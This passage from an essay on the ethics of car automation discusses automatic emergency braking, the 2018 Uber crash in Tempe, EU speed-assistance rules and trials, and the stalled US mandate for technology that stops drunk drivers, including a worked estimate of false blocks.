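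Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes its complaint that the same government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking. The group's charge of inconsistency is fair, although a driverless car can carry more expensive sensors than an ordinary one.

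Drivers call braking for no visible reason "phantom braking". In 2023 NHTSA began investigating 18 complaints about certain Freightliner trucks, some of which had come to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Land Line reports that the investigation is still open. We can't tell from 18 complaints how common the fault is without knowing how far these trucks travelled, and heavy trucks brake very differently from cars. The rate matters for the standard because needless braking is the main harm to weigh against the harm prevented in the consequentialist inequality. SlashGear's *NHTSA Proposes A New Deadline For Mandatory Automatic Emergency Brakes* notes that NHTSA welcomes data on AEB's practicality and suggests the agency might reconsider if unexpected braking proves to be a significant danger.

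### A guardian angel that gives no warning

A warning is useful only if the driver has time to respond to it. In *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Maurer, Erbach and colleagues tested how people react when a car overrides them without warning. The researchers came from the car supplier Bosch, Ulm University and two other German institutions, including an institute of digital ethics. Their 24 participants, half of them women, came from Bosch and a nearby university. All but one described their affinity for technology as high or very high.

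Each participant manually drove two routes in a simulator built around a BMW cockpit. On the first, a police car sped across the final junction just as the participant pulled away from the stop line. The simulated car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the second, the researchers asked participants to take a photograph and write a text message while driving, so that they missed the sign for their turning. At the last moment, the car braked hard and made the turn for them. Half the participants heard beeps when the car intervened, and half heard a voice explaining why.

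Most participants kept pressing the accelerator while the car avoided a collision with the police car. They had not decided to keep going, and their feet were simply still on the pedal, so pressure on the accelerator does not always mean the driver has chosen to continue. A designer should count only a new push on the accelerator as a driver override. Otherwise the system might stop braking for the people who most need it.

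On the second route, participants steered, braked or accelerated against the car, even though its intervention was taking them where they had agreed to go and so served their autonomy over ends. Their resistance suggests that people also care about control autonomy for its own sake, at least when the alternative is only a detour. Surprise may explain part of the resistance, since they had been looking at their phones.

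After the drives, 23 of the 24 participants wanted their own cars to have the version that prevents accidents. Opinions of the version that corrects a missed turning were mixed, and one participant worried about losing driving skills. People generally preferred the spoken explanation to the beeps. Almost everyone also wanted an advance warning, which isn't possible in such an emergency.

In the ethics questionnaire, however, only eight participants preferred to hand over control in critical situations, while ten said it would depend and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues treat this as a contradiction, but the findings may be compatible. The answers came from an open question about trust, and someone can welcome a rescue without wanting to hand over control beforehand.

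More important for designers, 14 participants said they would stop using such a system after it made a mistake, and only two said they would carry on. The simulated car never made a mistake, so the study measured opinions of a perfect system. It supports the general idea of a guardian angel but cannot show how many false activations drivers would tolerate.

### Whether a car has a duty to act

Maurer and colleagues claim that a car that senses a threat and can find a way to avoid it is "ethically obliged to intervene", but they give little argument for this. Goodall (2014) discusses the issue more fully in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asking what duty a vehicle has to other road users when it could protect them at some risk to its own occupants.

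Goodall first explains why a car often cannot leave the decision to the human. He cites a simulator study in which people who had been riding in an automated car got seven seconds' warning of a stopped car ahead. They still swerved and braked too much and failed to check their blind spots. No software can reliably predict what other road users will do seven seconds ahead, so the car must sometimes act without the human's approval.

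In his main example, an automated car is waiting at a crosswalk while a pedestrian crosses in front of it. A distracted driver approaches from behind at 30 mph. The automated car could pull into the next lane and save its passenger from a collision, but the distracted driver might then run over the pedestrian. If the automated car stays where it is, it absorbs the impact.

American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. Goodall lists exceptions for people contracted to rescue others, such as lifeguards; people with a special relationship to the victim, such as parents; people who caused the danger; and people under a special legal requirement. Someone who begins a rescue must also continue it, because others may have held back once the rescue began. Goodall assumes the law would treat the car like a reasonable person and concludes that the waiting car has no duty to protect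 the pedestrian.

Ethical theories require more of the car. A utilitarian would have it stay put even if its passenger ended up paralysed, because the pedestrian would otherwise die. Goodall thinks most people would find this unacceptable, since the passenger did nothing wrong. A deontologist might recognise a duty to rescue when the cost to the rescuer is comparable to the harm prevented, but nobody has defined "comparable" precisely enough for software. Goodall also considers programming cars to reflect public opinion, but objects that the public can be wrong. In one survey, for example, respondents valued the lives of older pedestrians less.

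Emergency braking is an easier case than Goodall's, in which the automated car is a bystander. A car about to hit someone is itself the source of the danger, which brings it close to the common-law exception for people who caused the predicament. Braking also usually protects the car's occupants, so the main burden on the driver is losing control, not being injured. If vehicles or their makers ever have a duty to act, they most plausibly have it when emergency braking is needed.

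The rule about unfinished rescues also has a counterpart in automatic emergency braking. A driver who feels the car begin to brake may rely on the system to finish. If the system then releases the brakes too soon, she could be worse off than if it had never intervened.

Goodall worries that carmakers will favour their own customers and hide this in complex software. He recommends testing by government or industry, because outsiders may be unable to work out from a single crash why the car acted as it did. The Uber investigators had an advantage because the company gave them its data.

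### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a road in Tempe, Arizona, at about 72 km/h. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a human operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, when she was more than 100 metres away.

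| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
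| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

(The table condenses the record in the NTSB report.)

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators for this and they encountered it routinely.

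Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software delayed its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber's reason, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, was that false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake up to its limits if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually.

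The car hit Herzberg at about 63 km/h and killed her. The operator began to turn the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

Removing only the one-second pause, which attracts the most attention, would have changed little. The following estimates are not in the NTSB's report, but they use its figures for speed and grip. They assume that the brakes respond immediately.

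| Braking | Approximate impact speed (km/h) |
|---|---|
| At full grip, 1.2 seconds before impact | 0; the car just stops in time |
| At 7 m/s², 1.2 seconds before impact | 28 |
| At 7 m/s² with Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, 1.2 seconds before impact | 56 |
| At full grip after the pause, 0.2 seconds before impact | 58 |
| What happened | 63 |

The limit on how quickly braking could increase mattered almost as much as the pause. It made sense for comfort and for the traffic behind, but in an emergency it removed most of the benefit of responding immediately.

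### The safeguards that were missing

Volvo had equipped the car with collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's installation switched both off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its emergency braking system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations the car missed her, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British research centre recreated the crash on a track with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly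 before hitting it.

Uber relied mainly on the operator to prevent a crash in an emergency. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, and while the car was moving she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it. Her last long look down began about six seconds before the impact, and she looked up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

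It also blamed Uber's safety culture, with good reason. The system was designed to rely on an attentive human, but about five months before the crash Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule in under a year, even though it seldom checked the recordings. People watching automation that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, and the operator in the crash had completed the same route 73 times.

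Leaving control with the operator was therefore a design decision, and several earlier decisions depended on it. Uber's engineers, like those who designed Auto GCAS, wanted to avoid needless interventions. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment at which a recovery still works and then acts, whereas Uber's software started waiting after it had already calculated that braking within its limits would not prevent the crash.

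After the crash, Uber gradually removed the pause, allowed the car to brake hard to make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's systems on. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### Where each theory finds fault

A consequentialist need not object in principle to a pause before emergency braking, because false alarms can injure people too. Other vehicles ran into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the year and a half before the crash, although the NTSB does not say whether needless braking was to blame. The agency accepts that briefly suppressing braking may be technically reasonable in a system still under development.

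The rule for unavoidable collisions is much harder to defend. Suppose the car is travelling at 72 km/h with 28 metres left. Braking immediately at 7 metres per second squared would reduce the impact speed to about 10 km/h, which a pedestrian would very probably survive. But Uber's rule called for only a gradual slowdown, because hard braking would not prevent the collision. The engineers gave no weight to reducing harm once a collision was certain. A consequentialist would also say that Uber overestimated the chance that the operator would deal with the hazard, even though its own recordings gave it reason to doubt this.

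For a deontologist, the main fault is that Uber exposed people to a danger they had not agreed to and then removed a protection against it. The distinction between doing and allowing harm does little to excuse the company. Its software was driving the car, so withholding the brakes was part of how it drove, not a failure to rescue a stranger. Herzberg was breaking Arizona law by crossing where she did, and the drugs in her blood may have impaired her judgement, but her mistake did not cancel the duty of drivers under state law to take due care to avoid any pedestrian.

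Hooker and Kim's test gives a similar result. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had reported people crossing outside crosswalks, so Uber's engineers could hardly have believed that nobody would ever be in a car's path.

The pause left the decision to a human, but one second could not give an inattentive person a real choice. The operator had not seen Herzberg, and the car gave no alert when the pause began, so she did not know that there was anything to decide. An alert at that point would probably have come too late, since she took about a second to start steering even after looking up. The earlier warning from Volvo's system would have given her more control of the car without taking the wheel or the brakes from her.

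Respect for the operator's autonomy could not have justified the wait in any case, because the person at risk was outside the car.

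## Speed assistance that the driver can overrule

Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compares the car's speed with the legal limit and, above the limit, either warns the driver or slows the car. It often acts against a driver who is knowingly speeding, whereas an emergency brake usually acts when the driver has missed something.

Even a little speeding matters in an emergency. At 50 km/h, the driver behind the stopped car had about a second to react. If she takes the same time to react at 60 km/h, she hits the car at about 41 km/h. IIHS's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), a draft from the American insurers' safety institute, reports that 11,288 people died in speed-related crashes in the United States in 2024, 29% of all road deaths.

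### The European rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) makes intelligent speed assistance (ISA) compulsory. The requirement began with new types of vehicle in July 2022. It extended to every new car on 7 July 2024, according to *Intelligent Speed Assistance mandatory on all new cars from Sunday 7 July*, a statement from the RAC, a British motoring organisation. The UK had not adopted the rule by then.

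*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) lets a car find the speed limit with cameras, maps, satellite positioning or a combination, but a numbered roadside sign takes precedence over the map. In an approval test of up to 400 km on public roads, the system must have the right limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. It need not account for limits that depend on the weather or the time of day, so a car could pass the test and still miss a lower limit that applies outside a school in the mornings.

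Carmakers can choose among four kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | What happens above the limit | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|
| Light and sound | A light flashes, and a sound follows after 3 to 6 seconds | 5 seconds of sound |
| Light and pedal | A light flashes, and the accelerator then vibrates or pushes back | 12 seconds at the pedal |
| Pedal alone | The accelerator pushes back within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
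| Speed control | The car cuts engine power within 1.5 seconds and may brake gently | Until the driver overrides it |

Only speed control intervenes, so a carmaker can comply with the law by fitting a system that only gives warnings. A driver who holds 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone may hear a five-second warning and then nothing more until he slows down, releases the accelerator and presses it again, or enters a zone with a lower limit. The Commission capped the warnings to avoid annoying drivers.

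A driver overrides speed control by pressing the accelerator harder, so a foot left resting on the pedal, as in Maurer and colleagues' simulator, does not trigger the override. Carmakers are not allowed to require drivers to floor the pedal, although a driver may choose that stricter setting. The override lasts until the car slows to the limit, the driver takes his foot off the pedal for more than six seconds, or the limit drops.

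Drivers can also switch ISA off completely, but it comes back on each time they start the car. The EU regulation requires a sequence of actions to switch off emergency braking, but not to switch off ISA. It also prohibits ISA systems that prevent drivers from exceeding the limit. Because signs can be missing, damaged or ambiguous, the Commission leaves the driver responsible for obeying the real limit, whatever the car displays.

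These rules may not cover every future car. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026) reports that the Commission plans to freeze safety standards for a new class of small car for ten years. The council wants ISA to apply in full to that class.

### Trials of the three versions

Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues (2008), in *ISA-UK intelligent speed adaptation*, classify ISA systems by how much control they have. An advisory system only informs or warns the driver. A voluntary system acts on the engine or brakes, but the driver decides when to use it. The driver cannot override a mandatory system.

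Carsten had worked on an earlier British project, which ended in 2000. In its short road trials, drivers complied less with a voluntary system as they got used to it. That system turned itself off whenever the speed limit changed, so drivers had to keep turning it back on. For the later trial, the researchers had the system turn itself on whenever it knew the limit. The European rule that ISA must turn back on at each start also makes assistance the default, but more weakly, because a driver who switches it off can leave it off for the whole journey.

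In the later trial, 79 drivers in and around Leeds and Leicestershire each drove a modified Skoda estate for six months. ISA was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last. When on, it used the throttle and brakes to keep the car within the speed limit, but drivers could override it by pressing a button on the steering wheel or flooring the accelerator. The drivers covered about 352,000 km with ISA active.

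With ISA on, the share of distance that drivers covered above the limit fell significantly on roads with limits of 30, 40, 50 and 70 mph. It did not fall significantly on 20 mph roads, or on 60 mph roads, where few people had been speeding. After the researchers switched ISA off, speeding returned to about its previous level. This suggests that the system restrained drivers without changing their habits, so it would have to stay on to keep reducing speeding.

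Drivers overrode the system most on 70 mph roads, where they did so for less than a fifth of the distance. Men, younger drivers and people who had said they intended to speed overrode it more than other drivers did. Carsten and colleagues conclude that the people who might benefit most tended to use it least. Even so, every group kept to the limits better with ISA than without it.

These results are more convincing than a survey's because the cars recorded speed ten times a second. But private motorists volunteered in response to newspaper adverts, and all the drivers knew that researchers were collecting data. Because the trial tested a system that slows the car, its results most directly support the speed-control option and provide little evidence about five seconds of beeping.

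Larger Swedish trials around 2000 compared several versions of speed assistance in about 4,500 vehicles. IIHS reports that speeding violations fell with every version. But most of the vehicles were in the town of Umeå and had only a warning buzzer. Carsten and colleagues also note that only the Lund trial systematically recorded the speeds drivers chose.

ETSC's *Intelligent Speed Assistance set for launch on all new EU vehicle types* estimates that overridable systems that cut engine power could reduce road deaths by 20%. This is a forecast by an organisation that campaigned for ISA, and no one has yet measured such a fall. The estimate also applies only when drivers leave the system on. If they switched it off for half their driving, it would save only as many lives as a system half as effective that they always left on.

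### Wrong limits and switching off

ETSC blames pressure from the car industry for the warning-only option. FERSI (2022), a forum of European road safety research institutes, reports ETSC's complaint that audible warnings irritated drivers in tests and that people would probably switch them off.

Data from cars on the road would be the best way to check this. The Commission required manufacturers to report how far people drive with ISA switched on and off, how often they override it and how long they wait before switching it off. National authorities were to pass on the totals at least every six months for two years from July 2024. Those totals do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many drivers switch ISA off. *Influencing the uptake of in-vehicle safety technologies and quantifying impacts*, from National Highways, the company that runs England's motorways, reports that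 some drivers disable systems they find intrusive, but gives no rate for ISA.

More is known about mistakes. Thatcham Research, a British centre funded by insurers, tested three cars on real roads. Awan (2026) reports the results for the worst and the best in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*.

| | Right limit, by distance | Right limit, at changes of limit |
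|---|---|---|
| Worst car | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Best car | 98.4% | 90.3% |

Both cars score above the European threshold of 90% by distance, although Thatcham did not run the official test. Accuracy by distance can be higher than accuracy at changes of limit because errors at a change can be short. Suppose a 20 km drive has 20 changes, and the car gets five of them wrong for 300 metres each. It shows the wrong limit for 1.5 km, so it is 92.5% accurate by distance but 75% accurate at the changes. Drivers notice the changes because the car prompts them to act at those points.

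All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 15 and 100 mph. A false reading in an advisory system causes a needless beep. If adaptive cruise control uses the same reading, the car may brake hard for no reason when there is traffic behind it.

These errors may be easier to fix than drivers' dislike of interference. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* reports that errors in company vehicles also clustered where limits change, and that most fleets had them corrected within a day. Drivers worried at first about losing control but accepted the system more with experience. But employees have less choice than private owners, so their acceptance may partly be resignation. Auto Express reports that Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for safety, now checks the accuracy of speed-limit information on the road. This gives carmakers a reason to do better than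 the legal minimum.

### Whose good the limiter serves

The moral case for compulsory speed limiters rests on the risk that a speeding driver imposes on pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists, who have not agreed to it and gain nothing from his earlier arrival. Mill's harm principle covers that conduct. A compulsory limiter looks like hard paternalism, and it may also save the driver's life, but the rule is not paternalistic if protecting others is enough to justify it.

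Speeding can cause harm across many trips even when the added risk on any single trip seems too small to count as harm. If each speeding trip adds a one in ten million chance of killing another person, the driver can reasonably call that negligible, yet a hundred million such trips would kill about ten people. All driving imposes some risk, and a society that wanted none would have to ban cars. Speed limits mark roughly how much risk people have agreed to accept in exchange for getting around, and a driver who exceeds them imposes more than that.

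The argument for limiting speed is weakest for a driver alone on an empty motorway at night. He endangers almost nobody else, so slowing him down mainly benefits him. A defender of limiters can say that the car cannot confirm the road is empty and that a rule has to cover many drivers. These points justify some unnecessary interventions, but they are also a reason to let the driver cancel them.

### Objections to a limiter

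Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently* quotes a critic who fears that "the car is going to decide what you can and can't do". The AA, a British motoring organisation, replies that the system only beeps and flashes, and that the driver stays in control. That is a good defence of an advisory system, but not of a system that actually limits speed. A better defence of limiters is that drivers never had a right to exceed the limit, so they lose the ability to speed but no legal freedom.

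A limiter reduces control autonomy, and that loss can matter, but it leaves autonomy over ends largely intact because the driver can still go wherever he likes. He usually loses little time. Driving 10 km at 50 instead of 60 km/h takes two minutes longer, even without traffic lights. After driving with ISA, the British participants were less likely to believe that speeding would get them there sooner and more likely to believe that it would make them feel good. For some of them, then, the main loss was probably pleasure, which is a real interest but a weak reason to endanger someone else.

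Emergencies raise a more serious problem. The Andersons' driver on the way to hospital is the standard example, but overtaking is far more common. A driver who must gain 60 metres to pass a lorry doing 80 km/h spends about 22 seconds on the wrong side of the road if she is held to 90 km/h, but about seven at 110 km/h. Participants in the British trial felt at greater risk when overtaking with ISA, even though they could override it. The usual reply, that a driver who knows her car is limited should not start such a manoeuvre, is sound advice but does not help her if the lorry speeds up when she is already alongside.

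Critics also worry that drivers will lose skill and a sense of responsibility. If a car makes speeding impossible, keeping to the limit no longer takes any self-control. But a limiter sets only a maximum, and the driver must still slow down for fog, bends and children. The British evidence is mildly reassuring. In one of the trials, observers who rode with the drivers recorded a mean score for bad driving of about 23 before ISA, about 4 with it, and about 9 after it was removed. However, drivers went through more amber lights with ISA on, perhaps to make up for lost time. Four months is too short to show whether skills decay over years. Even if a limiter did deprive drivers of practice in self-restraint, it would be hard to justify putting pedestrians at risk so that drivers could have that practice.

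The best reason to let drivers override a speed limiter is that the system sometimes gets the limit wrong. Even the best car in Thatcham's tests was wrong at about one limit change in ten, so a driver who passed 20 changes a day would meet about two errors. If the car reads a 30 limit as 50, the driver is free to speed, as he would be without the system, but if it reads a 70 limit as 30, it could slow him sharply in fast traffic. Engineers could reduce this danger by letting the car intervene only when its camera and map agree, and having it warn the driver otherwise. But until such systems are much more reliable, a limiter that the driver cannot override would sometimes create the danger it was meant to prevent, and it would be unfair to blame the driver.

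### What the override protects

A driver can override speed assistance for a justified reason, such as completing an overtaking manoeuvre or ignoring a limit the system has misread, or simply to go faster. The system cannot distinguish these cases because the driver presses the same pedal in each.

The British trial suggests that drivers overruled the system more often from preference than from need. Those who did so were mainly young men on motorways, a group not especially prone to medical emergencies, and motorway drivers do not have to overtake into oncoming traffic. Some may have sped up to match the vehicles around them, since participants also felt less safe with ISA in fast traffic. They would have less reason to do so if every car had the system.

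Because drivers can override it, ISA slows those who have drifted over the limit without noticing, most of whom would welcome the help, but not those who are determined to speed. This is the right result for preventing self-harm, where soft paternalism is easier to defend than hard paternalism. Where other people are at risk, it is nearly the reverse of what the harm principle suggests, because deliberate speeding is the conduct that society has the clearest right to stop.

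A limiter that drivers can overrule may still be a reasonable compromise. Much speeding is casual, and someone who drifts up to 57 km/h in a 50 zone may not care enough to press the accelerator harder. Such a limiter may also be politically acceptable where a stricter one would not be. IIHS cites a 2025 survey in which more than 60% of American drivers said they would accept warnings and about half said they would accept a system that slowed the car. In the British trial, 54% would have a voluntary system in their own car, while 56% approved of compulsory use by everyone. The two figures are too close to show a real difference, but they suggest that many people would accept a limit on themselves if it also applied to others.

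A designer could limit the override more closely to the situations that justify it. It might last only 30 seconds, which is long enough to pass a lorry, or require a firmer push in a town than on a motorway. The car could also record each use and ask the driver to explain frequent use. The Commission's rules largely rule out such records, since they forbid ISA systems to keep data on particular speeding incidents beyond what they need to function. The driver's privacy is worth protecting, but without a record nobody can tell whether the driver had a good reason for overriding the system.

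### Preventing speeding or punishing it

Speeding penalties leave the choice with the driver and hold him responsible afterwards. This lets a court consider circumstances that a speed limiter can't take into account, such as a bleeding passenger. Mill accepted that governments may take precautions against crime, but thought this power far more open to abuse than the power to punish. He thought the state could ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but because it also has innocent uses, he preferred labels and a register of buyers. Drivers also have a few legitimate reasons to exceed a speed limit, which supports a limiter they can override, with each override recorded, more than one they can't.

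However, a fine does not help someone the driver has already hit. Punishment prevents speeding only if drivers expect to be caught, and many evidently do not. In a 2024 American survey cited by IIHS, half of drivers admitted to exceeding a motorway limit by 15 mph in the past month. Police could catch more of them with many more cameras, but that would involve more surveillance than a device that holds the car at the limit and keeps no record.

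A limiter also enforces speed limits more strictly than any police force does. Authorities may have set some limits low because they expected drivers to exceed them a little. If cars enforced every limit exactly, governments would have to review those limits and could no longer defend them by saying that nobody takes them literally.

Limiters for people with a record of dangerous speeding combine prevention and punishment. Virginia and Washington State passed laws providing for them in 2025. A court or licensing authority has already examined the driver's conduct, so the restriction does not treat every motorist as a likely offender. The British findings on overrides support this approach, since the drivers most inclined to speed were the least likely to accept a voluntary system. For the same reason, such a driver should not be able to override the limiter with a slightly harder push, but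 might be allowed a small number of recorded overrides for an emergency or a misread sign.

There is less evidence about how well this works. IIHS describes a study in which frequent speeders in the United States sped much less with a system that warned them at 8 mph over the limit. But these drivers had volunteered, and the system only warned them. A driver under a court order may resent the device or borrow another car, so trials of volunteers probably overstate what a compulsory limiter would achieve.

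Without a limiter, these drivers would often lose their licences. In Hooker's terms, suspension is overkill because it prevents lawful journeys as well as speeding, and a driver without good public transport may lose his job. A limiter mainly stops the conduct that caused the danger, so it restricts him less than either a suspension or a car that refuses to let him drive.

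## The United States law on cars that stop impaired drivers

In Section 24220 of the 2021 Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, the US Congress told the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require that new cars be able to keep an impaired person from driving. The provision began as a bill called the HALT Drunk Driving Act. NHTSA has not yet written the rule, mainly because no sensor on the market can reliably detect a drunk driver without the driver having to do anything.

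*Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration (BAC) of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, the legal limit in most of the country. These were about 30% of all road deaths that year. NHTSA estimates that alcohol helped cause 94% of such crashes, so a perfect system in every car might prevent about 11,700 deaths a year. A real system would prevent fewer, and the benefit would grow slowly because the law covers only new vehicles.

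### What Congress asked for

Section 24220 lets NHTSA choose a system that monitors how a person drives for signs that she may be impaired, a system that detects a BAC at or above the legal limit, or a combination of the two. Any of these must work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action from the people in the car. The breath-test locks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers would not qualify, because the driver has to blow into them. The technology must also be able to "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". A cap on speed might meet this requirement, but a warning light alone would not.

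The law does not give anyone outside the car the power to turn it off, although critics call the requirement a "kill switch". Blaze Media's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), though hostile to the law, accepts that it gives neither the police nor the government a remote button and does not require cars to switch themselves off on the motorway. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn't Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* adds that no 2027 model will have to carry technology that detects drunkenness. The critics are right, more narrowly, that a car that met the standard could refuse its owner's command based on its own sensors.

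In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to cut off funding for the requirement, Dallas Express reports. Thomas Massie, the Kentucky Republican who proposed the cut, argues that the system would violate civil liberties, and he is co-sponsoring a bill to overturn the requirement, according to Soha's *Công nghệ chống lái xe khi say rượu*, a Vietnamese account of a Car and Driver article. Two other members of Congress, Dingell and Lujan (2025), wrote to the head of NHTSA to urge full implementation.

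By late October 2026, NHTSA had not formally proposed or issued a rule. The original deadline was November 2024, and the law allows an extension of up to three years, to 15 November 2027. Carmakers typically have no duty to fit a feature until NHTSA issues a final rule, so they would not have to install detectors just because NHTSA missed the second deadline.

### What the sensors measure

NHTSA opened the rulemaking with the notice *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023), in which it describes the main ways to detect impairment and asks the public about the weaknesses of these methods.

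| Method | What it measures | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Breath | Alcohol in the air the driver exhales | Mouthwash, or alcohol spilled on clothing |
| Touch | How skin tissue absorbs light at chosen wavelengths, which gives an estimate of BAC | Gloves, or a sober passenger who presses the sensor |
| Camera | Eye opening, pupil size, gaze and head position | Drowsiness, which can look like drunkenness; sunglasses |
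| Driving behaviour | Weaving, steering corrections and uneven speed | Driving automation that steers or holds the speed, which hides the signs |

Breath and touch sensors can give a reading before the car moves, while driving behaviour gives evidence only once the driver is on the road.

Alcohol in the blood is also an imperfect measure of impairment. Some regular drinkers develop a tolerance or learn to drive more cautiously after drinking, while other people drive badly below the limit. Crashes in which a driver had a BAC between 0.01 and 0.07 killed 2,041 people in 2020. NHTSA worries that a driver in that range might think she is safe to drive because the car starts.

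A BAC sensor has a moral advantage over a camera, because a car that won't start at 0.08 prevents only what the law already forbids. A camera that reacts to drooping eyelids may stop a driver who has broken no law and might need only a cup of coffee. The University of Iowa has a $2 million NHTSA grant to study this problem. Participants drive a simulator when alert, when drowsy, and at BACs of 0.08 and 0.12.

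### Why there is still no standard

US law requires a vehicle safety standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. When a manufacturer certifies a car, it must be able to know for certain whether the car will pass NHTSA's test. NHTSA told Congress in February 2026 that it could not yet write a standard meeting these requirements for technology that stops impaired drivers. Its reviewers had looked at hundreds of technologies and found none on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively.

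Since 2008 NHTSA has worked with a non-profit body linked to the car industry on breath and touch sensors for ordinary cars. In its previous report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), the agency expected a breath sensor to be available for licensing by the end of 2025. Carmakers would then need 18 to 24 months to build it into vehicles. The 2026 report still describes the sensors as not ready for cars sold to the public.

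To test breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that simulates a drunk person's exhaled breath, but it has no production car with such a sensor to try it on. The problem is partly circular, since carmakers have little reason to fit sensors before a standard exists. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) may give them a reason, because it plans to make features aimed at preventing impaired driving count towards its top safety award by 2030.

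NHTSA's main objection is that the technology is not accurate enough. It calls the error rate around the legal limit unacceptably high and says that no developer claims to come close to 99.9% accuracy. Some suppliers sound more confident. *Seeing Machines DMS tech detects alcohol-impaired driving* (Awan, 2025) reports one company's claim that its camera detects impairment at a BAC of 0.05 or higher. Autonomous Vehicle International quotes a Dr Lenné, who says that stopping drunk driving "is now a policy decision, not a technological one". A Michael Lenné, apparently the same person, co-wrote the simulator study described below, whose conclusions are much more cautious.

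### How many of the blocked drivers would be sober

NHTSA warns in its February report that even a system with 99.9% accuracy could make "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers it stops and impaired drivers it misses. The agency bases this concern on an estimated 227 billion car trips a year, but 0.1% of those is 227 million, well above the range it gives.

The report doesn't show how the agency calculated its range, so outsiders can only guess at the assumptions behind it. The range would fit an accuracy of between 99.99% and 99.999%. It would also fit a 99.9% accurate system installed in between 1% and 10% of cars, as might happen in the first years of a standard.

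A more useful question for the ethics is how many of the blocked drivers would be sober. The answer depends heavily on how rare impaired driving is. NHTSA cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode was one trip, about one trip in 1,800 had an impaired driver. Let *p* be the share of trips with an impaired driver, *s* the share of impaired drivers the system blocks, and *e* the share of sober drivers it blocks by mistake. The share of blocked trips with a sober driver is then

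(1 − *p*) × *e* / [(1 − *p*) × *e* + *p* × *s*].

"99.9% accurate" could mean several things. The table assumes that the system is right equally often about sober and impaired drivers.

| Accuracy | Sober trips blocked a year | Impaired trips blocked a year | Share of blocked trips with a sober driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 126 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127 million | 64% |
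| 99.99% | 23 million | 127 million | 15% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 127 million | 2% |

At 99.9% accuracy, nearly two-thirds of the people whose cars wouldn't move would be sober. The estimate of impaired trips is rough, but doubling it would lower that share only to 47%. A sober driver who makes three trips a day would be wrongly prevented from driving about once a year.

A consequentialist might still accept this. If the system prevented all 11,700 deaths, it would wrongly block about 19,000 trips for each life saved. If each driver lost an hour, the total would be a little over two years, far less time than most of the victims would lose by dying. But the argument fails if even one wrongful block in 19,000 leads to a death, for instance because someone cannot drive away from an attacker or get a child to hospital.

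The calculation also assumes that all drivers under the limit are equally likely to be stopped by mistake, but with a real sensor the risk would depend on how much they had drunk. Suppose a breath sensor's readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.005. It would then read 0.08 or more about 2% of the time for a driver at 0.07, and almost never for a driver who had drunk no alcohol. Most of this sensor's false activations would affect people close to the limit. They already drive somewhat worse than usual, so stopping them by mistake is a smaller wrong than stopping someone who has drunk no alcohol.

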